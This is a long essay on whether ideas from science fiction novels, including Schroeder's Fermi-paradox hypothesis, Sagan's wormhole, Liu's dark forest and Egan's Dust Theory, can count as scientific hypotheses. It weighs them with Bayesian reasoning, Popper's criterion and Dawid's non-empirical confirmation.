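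Their strongest objection is the lack of visible remains. A civilisation that lasted for millions of years could have built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its energy. Such a structure could outlast its builders, but searches near the Sun had found none. Schroeder's explorers find ruins wherever they go, so his hypothesis also implies a galaxy full of remains, although ruins on a planet's surface would be much harder to see from Earth than a Dyson sphere.

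Another objection concerns timing. By the estimates of planets' ages available in 2005, a typical civilisation would have appeared some 1.8 billion years ago if life elsewhere kept to Earth's pace, and Schroeder needs it to have faded since. Ćirković and his co-authors expressed the requirement as

$$t_{\text{planet}} + t_{\text{life}} + t_{\text{rise}} + t_{\text{spread}} \geq t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{decline}}$$

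where the terms on the left are the times at which the planet forms and then the times needed for intelligence to evolve, for a civilisation to rise and for it to spread. As printed, the condition becomes easier to meet the longer the decline takes. That looks like a slip, since a civilisation that fades slowly stays visible for longer. But readers can find the slip only because the requirement is there in symbols, which is an advantage that a character's speech in a novel does not have.

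Some invented figures show that the hypothesis requires almost every civilisation to decline. If 1,000 civilisations arose at random times during the past 5 billion years and each lasted 10 million years, about two should exist now. If 1 per cent of them escaped the decline, there should be about ten more, most of them extremely old. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* raises the same objection to self-destruction, which would do little to explain the silence if only 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves.

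The 2005 paper also offered a rival explanation. In 1999 the astrophysicist James Annis had suggested that gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions that can damage life across much of a galaxy, were once frequent enough to stop intelligence from evolving. They have become rarer, so civilisations may only now be appearing. Adaptationism explains little about such sudden catastrophes, which kill well-adapted species along with the rest.

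The last objection applies only to biologists who think evolution reaches intelligence so rarely that we are probably alone. They can't also say that many intelligent species have come and gone.

Ćirković and colleagues admitted that "none of these arguments are decisive", but thought that together they made the hypothesis "ultimately quite unlikely". That seems fair. Unlike the explorers in the novel, they had to account for the known ages of planets, failed searches and a competing explanation, none of which they could choose.

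Ćirković (2009) later reviewed answers to the paradox in *Fermi's Paradox*. He classed Schroeder's answer as the "rare mind" hypothesis and repeated the objection about missing remains. He preferred answers that need few separate causes. Nuclear war is a poor answer by this standard because many unconnected civilisations would all have to make the same mistake. Schroeder's answer does better if its single cause acts everywhere.

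Schroeder has since changed his mind. In *The Deepening Paradox*, a post on his website, Schroeder (2011) wrote that Ćirković and others had not disproved his central claim but had shown it was "not a show-stopper". A paper by Keith Wiley had persuaded him that even short-lived civilisations could build self-reproducing probes that would outlive them. By Wiley's cautious estimates, hundreds to billions of such probes should be in our solar system. Schroeder admitted that *Permanence* contains such machines.

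Schroeder later favoured the idea that advanced technology becomes indistinguishable from nature. Astronomers search for waste heat, light and radio signals, so they would miss a civilisation that wastes nothing. He thought that if life turns out to be common, the failure to detect civilisations will be evidence for this idea. It would be, but it would equally support other explanations that make civilisations brief or hard to see. His earlier theory remains true within the story of *Permanence*, even though he came to favour a different one.

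### *Contact* and the wormhole

In the summer of 1985 the astronomer Carl Sagan sent a draft of his novel *Contact* to Kip Thorne, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, and asked for help with the physics of gravity. According to *The Image of a Wormhole*, the heroine of the draft plunged into a black hole near Earth and emerged an hour later near the star Vega, 26 light years away. Physicists already knew that this wouldn't work. The difference in gravity between her head and her feet would kill her before she reached the black hole, unless its mass was more than about 10,000 times the Sun's. Nothing that falls into a black hole can come out, and any tunnel inside would almost certainly collapse.

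Thorne suggested a wormhole instead, a tunnel that joins two regions of space. The physicist Ludwig Flamm had noticed in 1916 that Einstein's equations allow one, but Flamm's kind closes so quickly that even light can't get through. Thorne and his student Michael Morris looked for a kind that people could travel through, and published the result in 1988.

Physicists usually start with some kind of matter and work out how it curves space. Morris and Thorne, in *Wormholes in spacetime and their use for interstellar travel*, started with the tunnel they wanted and worked out what matter it would need. Travellers had to be able to go both ways, survive the gravity and complete the trip in less than a year. In their simplest example, a circle round the tunnel at a distance l from its narrowest point has the circumference

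$$2\pi\sqrt{b_0^2 + l^2}$$

where b₀ is the radius of the narrowest point, called the throat. The circumference is smallest where l is zero and grows in both directions, so a traveller passes from one wide region through the throat into another. Einstein's equations then determine the matter, and in this example its energy density is negative everywhere.

That example has negative energy everywhere, but other traversable wormholes need matter that is nearly as strange. The matter in the throat must have a tension greater than its energy density, and a traveller who passed through fast enough would measure its energy as negative. No known material has these properties. Morris and Thorne called such matter "exotic" and thought that the laws of physics might forbid it, though nobody yet knew.

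Sagan added their result to *Contact* at the proof stage, and one of his characters works out that a kind of tension must be holding the tunnel open. A reader can learn some real physics from this passage because Sagan got it from Thorne, but the passage isn't evidence that wormholes exist.

Morris and Thorne found it hard to believe that nobody had discovered such simple solutions before, and *Morris-Thorne wormholes with a cosmological constant* records that Homer Ellis and Kirill Bronnikov had each published one in 1973. *Contact* raised the question of what a tunnel would need to be like for a person to use it, and this question attracted many more physicists to the subject than the earlier papers had.

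It also led them to problems that didn't need solving in the novel. According to a column in *Analog*, a later paper by Morris, Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever showed that general relativity seems to let a wormhole serve as a time machine. They used this to guess what a future theory of quantum gravity would have to prevent. Other physicists calculated that quantum theory confines the exotic matter to a band barely thicker than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which would in principle stop anyone from getting through. Nobody knows how to make a wormhole either, though *From Wormholes to the Warp Drive* mentions the possibility of catching a tiny quantum one, if they exist, and enlarging it.

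Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, give the energy for a wormhole throat with a radius of one metre as about −9.5 × 10⁴³ joules. This is comparable to the energy in Jupiter's entire mass, but negative. Some newer designs avoid negative energy but rely on other strange assumptions. Frans Klinkhamer's 2023 proposal, for example, requires defects in spacetime.

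### The warp drive

The starships in *Star Trek* travel faster than light by means of a "warp drive". In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre found a solution of Einstein's equations that does something similar, and noted the resemblance. Space contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it, and the ship rides between them in a bubble. In its usual form, the solution is

$$ds^2 = -c^2dt^2 + (dx - v f\,dt)^2 + dy^2 + dz^2$$

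Here ds is the separation between two nearby events, v is the speed of the bubble, and f is a function that equals 1 inside the bubble and 0 far away from it. A ship that moves with the bubble covers a distance dx = v dt, so the bracket is zero and only −c²dt² remains, as it does for someone standing still on Earth. The ship's clock therefore agrees with clocks on Earth, the crew feels no acceleration, and the formula sets no limit on v.

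The difficulty is again the matter required, because the walls of the bubble need vast amounts of negative energy and quantum effects can produce only minute quantities. Several physicists have since described warp bubbles that need only positive energy, most recently in 2024, but Vidal and colleagues report that others dispute them. The 2024 bubble also moves slower than light, so it would not allow the faster-than-light travel of *Star Trek*.

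Physicists have also worked out side effects. The bubble might sweep up particles on the way and release them on arrival as a burst of radiation, killing anyone at the destination. If a bubble one kilometre across collapsed, it should give off gravitational waves at about 300 kilohertz, which is too high for present detectors.

### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), a character reasons from two premises: every civilisation's first need is to survive, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Civilisations light years apart can't be sure of each other's intentions, and a weak one might overtake a strong one while their messages are still on the way. The character concludes that it is safest to destroy any other civilisation you find, so those that survive keep quiet, like armed hunters in a dark forest. The character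 tests the theory by broadcasting the position of a star, and somebody destroys the star, but Liu chose that outcome, so it isn't evidence about the real universe.

Ćirković's 2009 review describes one forerunner of the idea, the "deadly probes" hypothesis, in which self-reproducing weapons wipe out young civilisations. The astronomer and novelist David Brin wrote in 1983 that it was one of only two explanations that fitted the observations without needing many separate causes.

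Since Liu's novel appeared, researchers have examined whether the conclusion follows. In 2018 Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis compared first contact to a game between two sides in the Cold War. To illustrate such a game with invented scores, suppose each side scores 4 if neither strikes and 2 if both do. If only one strikes, it scores 3 and its victim scores 0. Peace is best for both. But if you think there is a probability p that the other side will strike, holding fire is worth 4(1 − p) on average and striking is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p. Striking is better when p is more than one third, so two peaceful civilisations could destroy each other out of moderate suspicion.

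The result of this game depends on the scores and on there being only two players. Janne Korhonen had already pointed out in 2013 that an attacker must also fear witnesses. It escapes punishment only if it identifies, hits and destroys its target and no undetected civilisation retaliates. Even if it is 95 per cent sure of each of these four things, the chance of all four is only 81 per cent.

In 2024 Jebari and Andrea Asker argued that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more. In their view, since these civilisations have not attacked us, something must be restraining them, and we would have no need to strike first. In the same year Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy concluded that a strong civilisation may attack a growing one if it is unsure of its intentions and expects to fall behind. But their model assumes that attacks and observations take no time, regardless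 of distance.

In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) compared sixteen analyses of whether to strike first and found that ten assume every civilisation knows which others exist. In a real galaxy, none could know this. An unseen civilisation might punish an attack, attack the neighbour itself, or even help.

Dam then calculated how much this matters in a case that should favour striking, where your neighbour is certain to keep attacking you. In one example, divided into three steps of time, you can expect to be there at the start of 2.63 steps if you strike and 1.91 if you do nothing. The advantage of striking is therefore about 0.72. If some unseen party acts, though, doing nothing could turn out better than striking by almost 0.9. Striking is sure to be the better bet only if the probability that an unseen party acts is at most

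$$\frac{0.722}{0.722 + 0.9} \approx 0.445$$

Above that limit, some possible beliefs about the unseen parties favour doing nothing. The limit falls to about 4 per cent with 200 later steps instead of two, and it is always below one half unless you already know that every alternative would destroy you.

Dam also shows that striking might save you by accident. It could reveal you to a weak enemy, whose attack would make a strong enemy less sure of finding you still there. If the strong enemy has only one shot, it may then fire at somebody else. The calculations show that Liu's premises do not settle whether to strike without further assumptions about civilisations that nobody has seen, and Dam recommends neither striking nor holding fire.

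*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) presents a new motive for hiding. It argues that civilisations that travel at nearly the speed of light are vulnerable, because rivals can develop rapidly while little time passes on board. The paper calls this a "strong motivation" for the dark forest. But a motive for hiding is not evidence that anyone hides, and hiding would explain the silence only if nearly every civilisation did it. Earth's atmosphere has also contained oxygen, a sign of life that distant astronomers could detect, for more than two billion years, and nobody has destroyed the planet, which counts somewhat against the dark forest. Liu could reply that the hunters wait for signs of technology.

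### Did any novelist anticipate relativity?

The philosopher David Kyle Johnson accepts in *The science reality behind science fiction* that science fiction has foreseen many inventions, but denies that it anticipates scientific discoveries. He says that no writer envisioned relativity or quantum mechanics before physicists discovered them, and that fiction explaining how the world works has "never happened".

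The best candidate for relativity is H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), published ten years before Einstein's theory. Its hero says that there is no difference between time and the three dimensions of space, except that our consciousness moves along it. Physicists after Einstein did come to treat time as a fourth dimension, but it differs from the others in a way that Wells did not foresee. A ship that travels 3 light years in 5 years, as measured from Earth, has a clock that shows

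$$\sqrt{5^2 - 3^2} = 4 \text{ years}$$

If time were another direction in space, this formula would have a plus sign, as in Pythagoras's theorem, and the clock would show about 5.8 years. Relativity depends on the minus sign, which Einstein reached by thinking about the speed of light. The idea that time is a fourth dimension is also older than Wells. Jean d'Alembert mentioned it in 1754.

Fiction has no comparable candidate for quantum mechanics. In 1900, Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts because he needed it to match measurements of the radiation from hot objects. A novelist without those measurements had no reason to think of it.

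Schroeder proposed an explanation that scientists took up, so Johnson's broader claim is too strong if it means that no novelist has done this. It holds if it means that no such explanation has turned out to be right. Scientists also took the idea of the Dyson sphere from a novel, but it concerns what a civilisation might build, not how nature works. Centauri Dreams' *Stapledon's Hawk* (2022) notes that the physicist Freeman Dyson credited the idea to Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), in which every solar system has a "gauze of light traps". In 1960 Dyson added that such a structure would give off waste heat, which told astronomers what to search for.

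The closest counterexample to Johnson comes from Edgar Allan Poe. In *Eureka* (1848) he suggested that the night sky is dark because light from the most distant stars has not had time to reach us, which is the main part of the explanation that astronomers now accept. But *Eureka*, which Poe called a prose poem, is an essay on the universe and not a story. Poe also had no figures to support his suggestion. In 1901 the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated how far the stars would have to extend to cover the whole sky, and found that they could not have been shining long enough for light to reach us from that distance.

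## Judging hypotheses that cannot be tested

Poe's explanation of the dark night sky came more than fifty years before Kelvin's calculation. Other ideas have gone untested for longer, and some may never be tested. People call all of these ideas untestable, a word that covers four different situations.

Some hypotheses cannot be tested yet but could be later. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, once they had a powerful enough accelerator. Schroeder's claim that conscious species lose their consciousness is also this kind of hypothesis, since explorers could in principle go and look. People are bad at predicting which tests will stay impossible. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, but within thirty years astronomers were identifying the elements in them from dark lines in starlight.

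Scientists can test some hypotheses only through a wider theory that implies them. Nobody can look inside a black hole and report back, but general relativity describes the inside, and physicists have tested general relativity in many other settings.

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observations. In 1921, Bertrand Russell gave the extreme example that the world might have sprung into existence five minutes ago, full of people who "remember" a past that never happened. Every fossil and diary would look the same as if the world were old.

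A claim can also be definite even though no test or testable theory could help us judge it. For example, if a region so distant that its light will never reach the Earth contains a finite number of stars, that number is either even or odd, but nobody will ever have a reason to prefer one answer.

### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could prove it false. He worried about theories such as Freud's psychoanalysis, whose defenders could explain whatever a patient did. In *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018), the physicist Sean Carroll agrees with Popper that theories should be definite and should have to account for what we observe, but he gives several reasons to reject Popper's criterion.

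A single observation rarely refutes a theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they made the same guess, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. In 2011 an experiment called OPERA seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Few physicists concluded that relativity was wrong, and the cause turned out to be a loose cable. Popper held that scientists may rescue a theory with a new assumption, as they did with Neptune, if they can test the assumption. That is good advice, but it doesn't tell them when to stop looking for errors in an experiment.

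Carroll also points out that testability has degrees. At one extreme, no imaginable observation could conflict with the theory. Next are theories whose tests we can imagine but could never carry out, and then those whose tests are physically possible but hopeless in practice, such as one that needs a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy. Some theories have tests that could rule out only certain versions of them. At the other extreme, an experiment that people can do would settle the matter. Carroll thinks the important line comes right after the first group, because only those theories contain no claim about the world. The others might be true even if no one can find out.

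Popper's question is still worth asking about a novelist's idea. Schroeder's claim does well, since real archaeologists could dig up evidence against it.

### Priors and old evidence

Carroll proposes using Bayes' rule instead. A hypothesis that no future experiment can test still has a prior probability, and existing observations can be evidence for or against it.

Simplicity affects a hypothesis's prior probability. Carroll compares general relativity with an otherwise identical theory in which gravity starts pushing things apart in the year 2100. Both theories fit every observation so far, and both are testable, but no sensible physicist would give them the same probability. This is not only a matter of taste, because gravity might reverse in 2100, 2101 or any later year, and the probabilities of all these possibilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent. If someone allows a 1 per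 cent chance of a reversal during the next thousand years and has no reason to favour any particular year, each year gets a chance of 1 in 100,000.

The same reasoning is the best answer to Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. It could also have begun six minutes ago, or with any of an enormous number of false pasts, so each version gets very little probability. Each version also requires countless records to agree by coincidence.

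A hypothesis has a higher prior if it fits with theories that already have support. Carroll's main example is the multiverse, the idea that some regions far beyond the space we can see have different conditions, perhaps even different particles and forces. According to the theory of inflation, space expanded extremely fast in its first moments. In many versions of inflation, this expansion stops in some places and continues in others, which produces many separate regions. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) therefore describes the multiverse as a prediction of theories that scientists could in principle prove wrong.

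Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that inflation of this kind took place, and an 80 per cent chance that it would have produced a multiverse. The chance that a multiverse exists is then at least 40 per cent. If new measurements of the early universe reduced the 50 per cent to 10 per cent, that minimum would fall to 8 per cent without anyone looking for another universe. The link between natural selection and Schroeder's idea is much looser, because biologists can't use natural selection to calculate what happens to species with advanced technology.

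Evidence known before a theory was proposed can still strongly support it. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers had known about the discrepancy for over fifty years when Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. He had no new data, but Carroll says he was right to become much more confident in his theory.

Carroll thinks something similar happened to the multiverse hypothesis after a discovery in 1998. Empty space may contain energy that drives the universe apart, and the cosmological constant is the amount of that energy. Simple estimates make it about 120 powers of ten larger than astronomical observations allowed. Many physicists suspected that some unknown mechanism made it exactly zero. In 1987 Steven Weinberg considered a multiverse in which the constant differs from region to region. Where it is large,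 matter flies apart before galaxies can form, so nobody is there to measure it. Observers should therefore find a small value, but there is no reason for it to be zero. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, as it would if the constant were small but not zero.

Suppose that before 1998 a physicist gave a 70 per cent chance to a mechanism that makes the cosmological constant zero, 25 per cent to one that makes it small but not zero, and 5 per cent to the multiverse. Suppose also that the chance of finding roughly the value that astronomers found was 0 on the first hypothesis, 0.1 on the second and 0.3 on the third. The discovery then rules out the first hypothesis and raises the probability of the second to 62.5 per cent and of the multiverse to 37.5 per cent.

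The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, object that defenders of the multiverse could explain any result this way, since every value of the constant occurs somewhere. This isn't quite right about Weinberg's argument, which implies that nobody could find a value too large for galaxies to form, and that finding one vastly below that limit would be surprising. But the objection applies to the figure of 0.3, which depends on how common each value is among regions that contain observers. If there are infinitely many regions, it is unclear how to compare the number that have each value. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes it as the main new puzzle the multiverse raises. Carroll thinks that a century from now a reasonable person's confidence in the multiverse could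 still be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

The series *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) acknowledges that most cosmologists think the multiverse makes no testable predictions, and tries to change their minds. One paper in the series considers places unlike the Earth, such as planets covered in water and planets that drift through space without a star. These make up a much larger share of the possible homes for life across the multiverse than in our universe alone. If they are nearly as suitable for observers as the Earth is, finding ourselves on a planet like ours would be surprising if there is a multiverse, but less surprising if there isn't. Biologists may one day learn how suitable such places are, and their findings could then be evidence about whether there is a multiverse, although the calculation still needs a way of counting universes.

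Evidence cannot favor one observationally equivalent hypothesis over another, because the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds stay where the priors put them. Theories of gravity are a real example. In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime caused by matter. Two other versions of the theory have the same equations of motion but attribute gravity to a kind of twisting or to changes in length. *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (2025) concludes that the data do not favor any of the three. Some physicists and philosophers would say that these are the same theory in different words, so there is nothing to choose between. Others think that at most one of them describes what gravity really is, but to choose one they have to rely on simplicity or some other feature of the prior.

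### The Dust Theory

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) contains an idea that seems even harder to test than the multiverse. Its characters can make Copies, which are conscious computer simulations of people. Paul Durham experiments on a Copy of himself, which counts to ten while the computer computes the moments of its experience out of order or divides the work among distant machines. The Copy counts as usual and notices no difference.

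Durham concludes that the order and location of a mind's moments don't matter, and that no computer is needed either. He thinks the moments could be scattered across space and time like dust, among unrelated events, and the mind would still experience them in their proper sequence. The same dust, arranged differently, would contain every other possible mind and every possible world with observers in it.

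Besides explaining the Copy's calm, the Dust Theory would answer the old questions of why there is a universe at all and why its laws allow life. According to the theory, nobody had to create our world or choose its laws, because every arrangement that contains observers is real to those observers. Durham persuades rich Copies to pay for a simulated universe, which he runs for a short time and then switches off. He expects it to go on in the dust, and in the novel it does, because Egan decided that it would.

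The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel set out a similar argument step by step in *The Dust Hypothesis* (2009). It assumes that a mind can be made of anything, as long as its states are related in the right way. It also assumes that a mind could exist for one second in every ten, or partly in Paris and partly in Rio, and that its states could occur in any order and without any contact with the outside world. If these assumptions are true, and the universe is so large that an equivalent of each of your mental states occurs somewhere by chance, then a duplicate of your mind is spread across space and time.

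Schwitzgebel considers this conclusion absurd and looks for a faulty step. Perhaps only brains can be conscious, or perhaps thinking is so complicated that its states would never occur by accident, even in a vast universe. Or perhaps the states of a mind must cause one another, which scattered states do not. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers first posted in 2007, Egan replies that on his theory causes are nothing more than correlations between states, which the dust also has. Schwitzgebel has doubts about the causal requirement too, because if lightning created a perfect duplicate of someone by chance, the duplicate would seem to have a mind without the usual causes.

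### The faults that Egan concedes

Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously, and his answers to readers include several faults in the story.

Durham's computer skips ahead ten seconds, calculates the Copy's state and then fills in the earlier moments. Egan agrees that this is almost certainly impossible, because a computer could hardly find the later state without first calculating thousands of states in between. A reader's page called *Dust* also objects that the final state would have to include memories of a count that had not yet taken place. Egan wrote the scene this way to keep a difficult idea simple. He suggests that the computer could have calculated the states in between in a disguised form, by scrambling how it stored the data. But then the Copy might have had its experiences during that calculation, so skipping ahead would give no evidence about the order in which experiences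 can occur.

More seriously, Durham's experiments prove nothing. The Copy's final state depends only on its starting state, not on how the computer runs the simulation. The Copy will say that it counted to ten and noticed nothing unusual, whether or not it had any experiences while its moments were out of order. Its report is equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Egan says the Copy realises this, and that someone obsessed with the idea might still try the experiment just in case.

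Readers have also asked why the characters try so hard if every possible version of their lives will happen anyway. Egan answers that some people would give up and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story.

Greg Egan learned of another fault in his novel *Permutation City* in 2009 from the mathematician Yair Glasner. The universe that the character Durham creates is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. Durham starts it in a "Garden of Eden" state, one that the rule can never produce from an earlier state. He thinks anyone who lives in it and traces its history back to that state will know that no other history could have led to the present.

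Suppose an automaton has only four states, A, B, C and D, and a rule that determines which state follows each of them. If no state leads to A, making it a Garden of Eden state, then all four must lead to B, C or D, so at least two lead to the same one. Someone who finds the automaton in that state can't tell which of the two came before it. The mathematicians Edward Moore and John Myhill proved that if an automaton on an infinite grid has Garden of Eden states, some of its states likewise have more than one possible past. Durham chose his starting state to guarantee a unique history, but such a state can exist only under a rule that lets different histories merge.

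These faults weaken Durham's reasoning but don't refute the theory. Egan says he has not heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. But nobody has refuted Garfinkle's universe on those grounds either, and we don't live in it, so the lack of a logical refutation doesn't show that the theory is true of our world.

### A world that is too orderly

Egan rejects the theory because of what we observe in the actual world. The laws of nature are simple and seem to be the same everywhere, which is far more order than observers need, since an observer only needs a mind that holds together for a while. Egan thinks that if the dust contained every arrangement with such observers in it, arrangements with chaotic surroundings would outnumber the orderly ones by billions to one.

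Suppose there is one orderly arrangement for every billion chaotic ones. If the Dust Theory is true, the probability that an observer will see an orderly world is about one in a billion. If the world has stable laws, that probability is close to 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about a billion to one against the theory. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of the Dust Theory should, after seeing an orderly world, give it about one chance in ten million. Even if only a thousandth of the probability outside the Dust Theory belonged to worlds with stable laws, the ratio would still be about a million to one.

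So there could always be evidence for or against the theory, although Durham's experiments couldn't test it. Readers get this evidence from the world rather than the novel, for example from the sunrise, or from the fact that light from distant galaxies shows the same chemical elements as light from a laboratory lamp.

Cosmologists use a very similar argument. If the universe lasts long enough, random movements of particles will very occasionally assemble a working brain with false memories. Over an endless future, these "Boltzmann brains" would vastly outnumber people who evolved, and most of them would experience chaos. Don Page pointed out in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) that our orderly observations would then be highly atypical. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), he concludes that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to deal with such theories.

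Some Boltzmann brains, which form through random fluctuations, would have exactly the experiences you are having now. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) argues that if a theory implies you are probably one of them, it also implies that your memories of the evidence for the theory are probably false. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, because it can't be both true and justifiably believed.

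The argument also seems to count against the standard model of cosmology, a problem that *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) discusses. The model fits the observations well, but it predicts an endless future and so seems to predict Boltzmann brains. Cosmologists haven't abandoned it but look for a missing piece, such as a reason why the universe will end. The 2025 paper proposes a more mundane one that requires no new physics. A well-supported theory can survive a problem like this for a while, but the Dust Theory has no other support, so Egan's objection is much more damaging to it.

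### Replies on behalf of the dust

Egan's comparison already leaves out every arrangement without observers, so it does not help to reply that observers can exist only where there is some order and that we were therefore bound to find ourselves in an orderly place. A bolder version of the reply is that only people in orderly worlds would find the Dust Theory odd enough to doubt, but anyone could use the same argument to protect any theory from any observation.

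The reply that nobody knows how to count the arrangements is harder to answer. If there are infinitely many orderly ones and infinitely many chaotic ones, "a billion to one" may not mean anything. If we count upwards through the whole numbers, one in every billion is a multiple of a billion. But we could also list them as 1, one billion, 2, two billion, 3, three billion and so on. Each whole number still appears exactly once, yet half of the list consists of multiples of a billion. The proportion depends on the order of the list, and the Dust Theory gives no order, which is the measure problem again.

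The reply doesn't help the theory much, because without a way of counting, the theory doesn't predict order either. Its defenders need a rule that gives orderly arrangements more weight and a reason to accept that rule.

The physicist Markus Müller has proposed such a rule as part of Algorithmic Idealism, a close relative of the Dust Theory. He and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen debate it in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026). According to Müller, you are at each moment an abstract pattern of information, and there is no physical world underneath. He proposes a law that gives the chance that each possible pattern will come next, with higher chances for patterns that a short computer program could produce from the present one.

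In the mathematics that Müller uses, each extra bit in the shortest program roughly halves the weight. If each chaotic continuation of your life needs 30 more bits than the orderly one, it has about a billionth of the weight, so a billion chaotic continuations together weigh about as much as the orderly one. If each needs 40 more bits, the orderly one is about 1,100 times as likely as the billion chaotic ones combined. Müller also proves that a self following this law has a good chance, in the long run, of having experiences that fit a simple external world. He uses the same rule against Boltzmann brains, since on his view their number doesn't matter.

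McQueen objects that the theory doesn't make clear what passes from one pattern to the next. It could be a self that exists in addition to the patterns, or the self could be just the series of patterns, and McQueen argues that neither option works. Another weakness is that the rule Müller uses to answer Egan adds a new assumption, which has the same role as the laws of nature in ordinary physics.

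In everyday life the amended theory predicts what physics predicts, so observation can't decide between them. Müller thinks their predictions differ in unusual cases, such as when someone makes many simulated copies of you and you want to know which one you will wake up as. But only you would find out what happened next. The evidence against the Dust Theory doesn't count against the amended theory, because the amended theory predicts almost the same observations as the view that there is a physical world.

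### When nobody can find a rival

The philosopher Richard Dawid believes that scientists can have good reason to trust a theory before anyone has tested it. His main example is string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to unite gravity with the other forces. Its most distinctive effects would appear only at energies far higher than any accelerator can reach.

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, calls evidence empirical if it is the kind of thing the theory could predict. Other observations, such as facts about how the search for theories has gone, can also support a theory, and he calls this support "non-empirical confirmation". He excludes beauty, elegance and gut feeling because people can't measure them reliably and no observation connects them with a theory's success.

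Dawid relies on three arguments. The first, the no-alternatives argument, is that scientists have looked hard for a rival theory and failed to find one. The second is that similar theories in the same field have usually succeeded once tested. The third is that a theory designed to solve one problem has unexpectedly solved others. Dawid thinks all three suggest that few theories could fit the facts, which makes it more likely that scientists have already found the right one.

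Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014) that a failed search for rivals to a theory can raise the theory's probability. They assume that increasing the number of possible rivals never makes scientists more likely to have already found a correct theory or more likely to fail to find a rival, and that at least one such increase makes both less likely. They also assume that the failed search affects the theory's probability only through what it suggests about the number of rivals, and that this number is independent of how hard the problem is. Frederik Herzberg later removed the last assumption in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014).

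The theorem is easiest to see with only two possibilities, few rivals or many. Write T for the claim that the theory is right and F for the failure to find a rival. Let q be the probability that there are few rivals. The theory is right with probability t₁ if there are few and t₂ if there are many, and the search fails with probability f₁ or f₂. Then

$$P(T \mid F) - P(T) = \frac{q(1-q)(t_1 - t_2)(f_1 - f_2)}{P(F)}$$

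Every factor on the right is positive, so a failed search always raises the theory's probability. Suppose that few and many rivals are equally likely, that the theory is right with probability 0.6 if there are few and 0.1 if there are many, and that the search for rivals fails with probability 0.8 and 0.4 in those two cases. The theory then starts with a probability of 0.35, and the search has a 0.6 probability of failing. By the formula, failure raises the theory's probability by 0.05/0.6, or about 0.08, to 0.43.

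With the same figures, if scientists find a rival, it becomes more likely that many rivals exist, and the theory's probability drops from 0.35 to 0.225.

"Right" here means that the theory agrees with everything anyone could observe. Dawid and colleagues count theories as one if they predict the same observations, as some versions of quantum mechanics do. Their argument therefore can't show which of those theories is true. It still works if a theory might have infinitely many rivals, as long as this isn't certain.

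Dawid and colleagues admit that a search for rival theories may also fail because the problem is too hard. Suppose the probability is 0.5 that the problem is too hard, in which case the search fails 95 per cent of the time, however many rivals there are. The failure then raises the theory's probability only from 0.35 to about 0.38, but raises the probability that the problem is too hard from 0.5 to 0.61. This is why Dawid thinks the no-alternatives argument needs support from the other arguments. For example, if scientists in a field have often found theories that later passed their tests, they can probably find rivals if there are any.

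People have rarely searched in this way for alternatives to a novelist's answer to a scientific puzzle. Schroeder needed one explanation of the silent sky that would make a good story, and he had no reason to look for every other explanation and rule it out. Scientists who have looked keep finding rivals, so anyone who applies the argument to Fermi's paradox has to use the lower figure. The Dust Theory also has an obvious rival, the view that we live in a physical world with stable laws. The argument from track record doesn't help novelists either, since no novel's new explanation of how nature works has turned out to be right. And when a theory in a novel unexpectedly explains something else in the story, that isn't evidence for the theory, because the author arranged it.

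### The critics of non-empirical confirmation

Ellis and Silk accuse Dawid and others of "moving the goalposts". They argue that conclusions from mathematics need not apply to the real world and that beautiful theories have often been wrong. Their examples include the steady-state theory, in which the universe had no beginning, and Kelvin's theory that atoms were vortices. They want physicists to say what evidence would persuade them to give up a theory, and to stop calling the theory scientific if they can't. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* describes the meeting of physicists and philosophers held in Munich in December 2015 in response to their call.

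Part of this dispute is about the word "confirmed". Most physicists call a theory confirmed when experiments have established it beyond reasonable doubt, while Bayesian philosophers say that evidence confirms a theory if it makes the theory any more probable. Dawid says that he means only the second, and that no non-empirical argument has ever established a theory conclusively. The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, agrees that scientists have always used such arguments to decide which ideas to trust. Einstein, for example, believed in general relativity before anyone had measured the bending of starlight. But Rovelli thinks that talk of degrees of belief hides the difference between established and speculative theories, since people trust their lives to Newton's mechanics every day and no sensible person would do that with a prediction of string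 theory.

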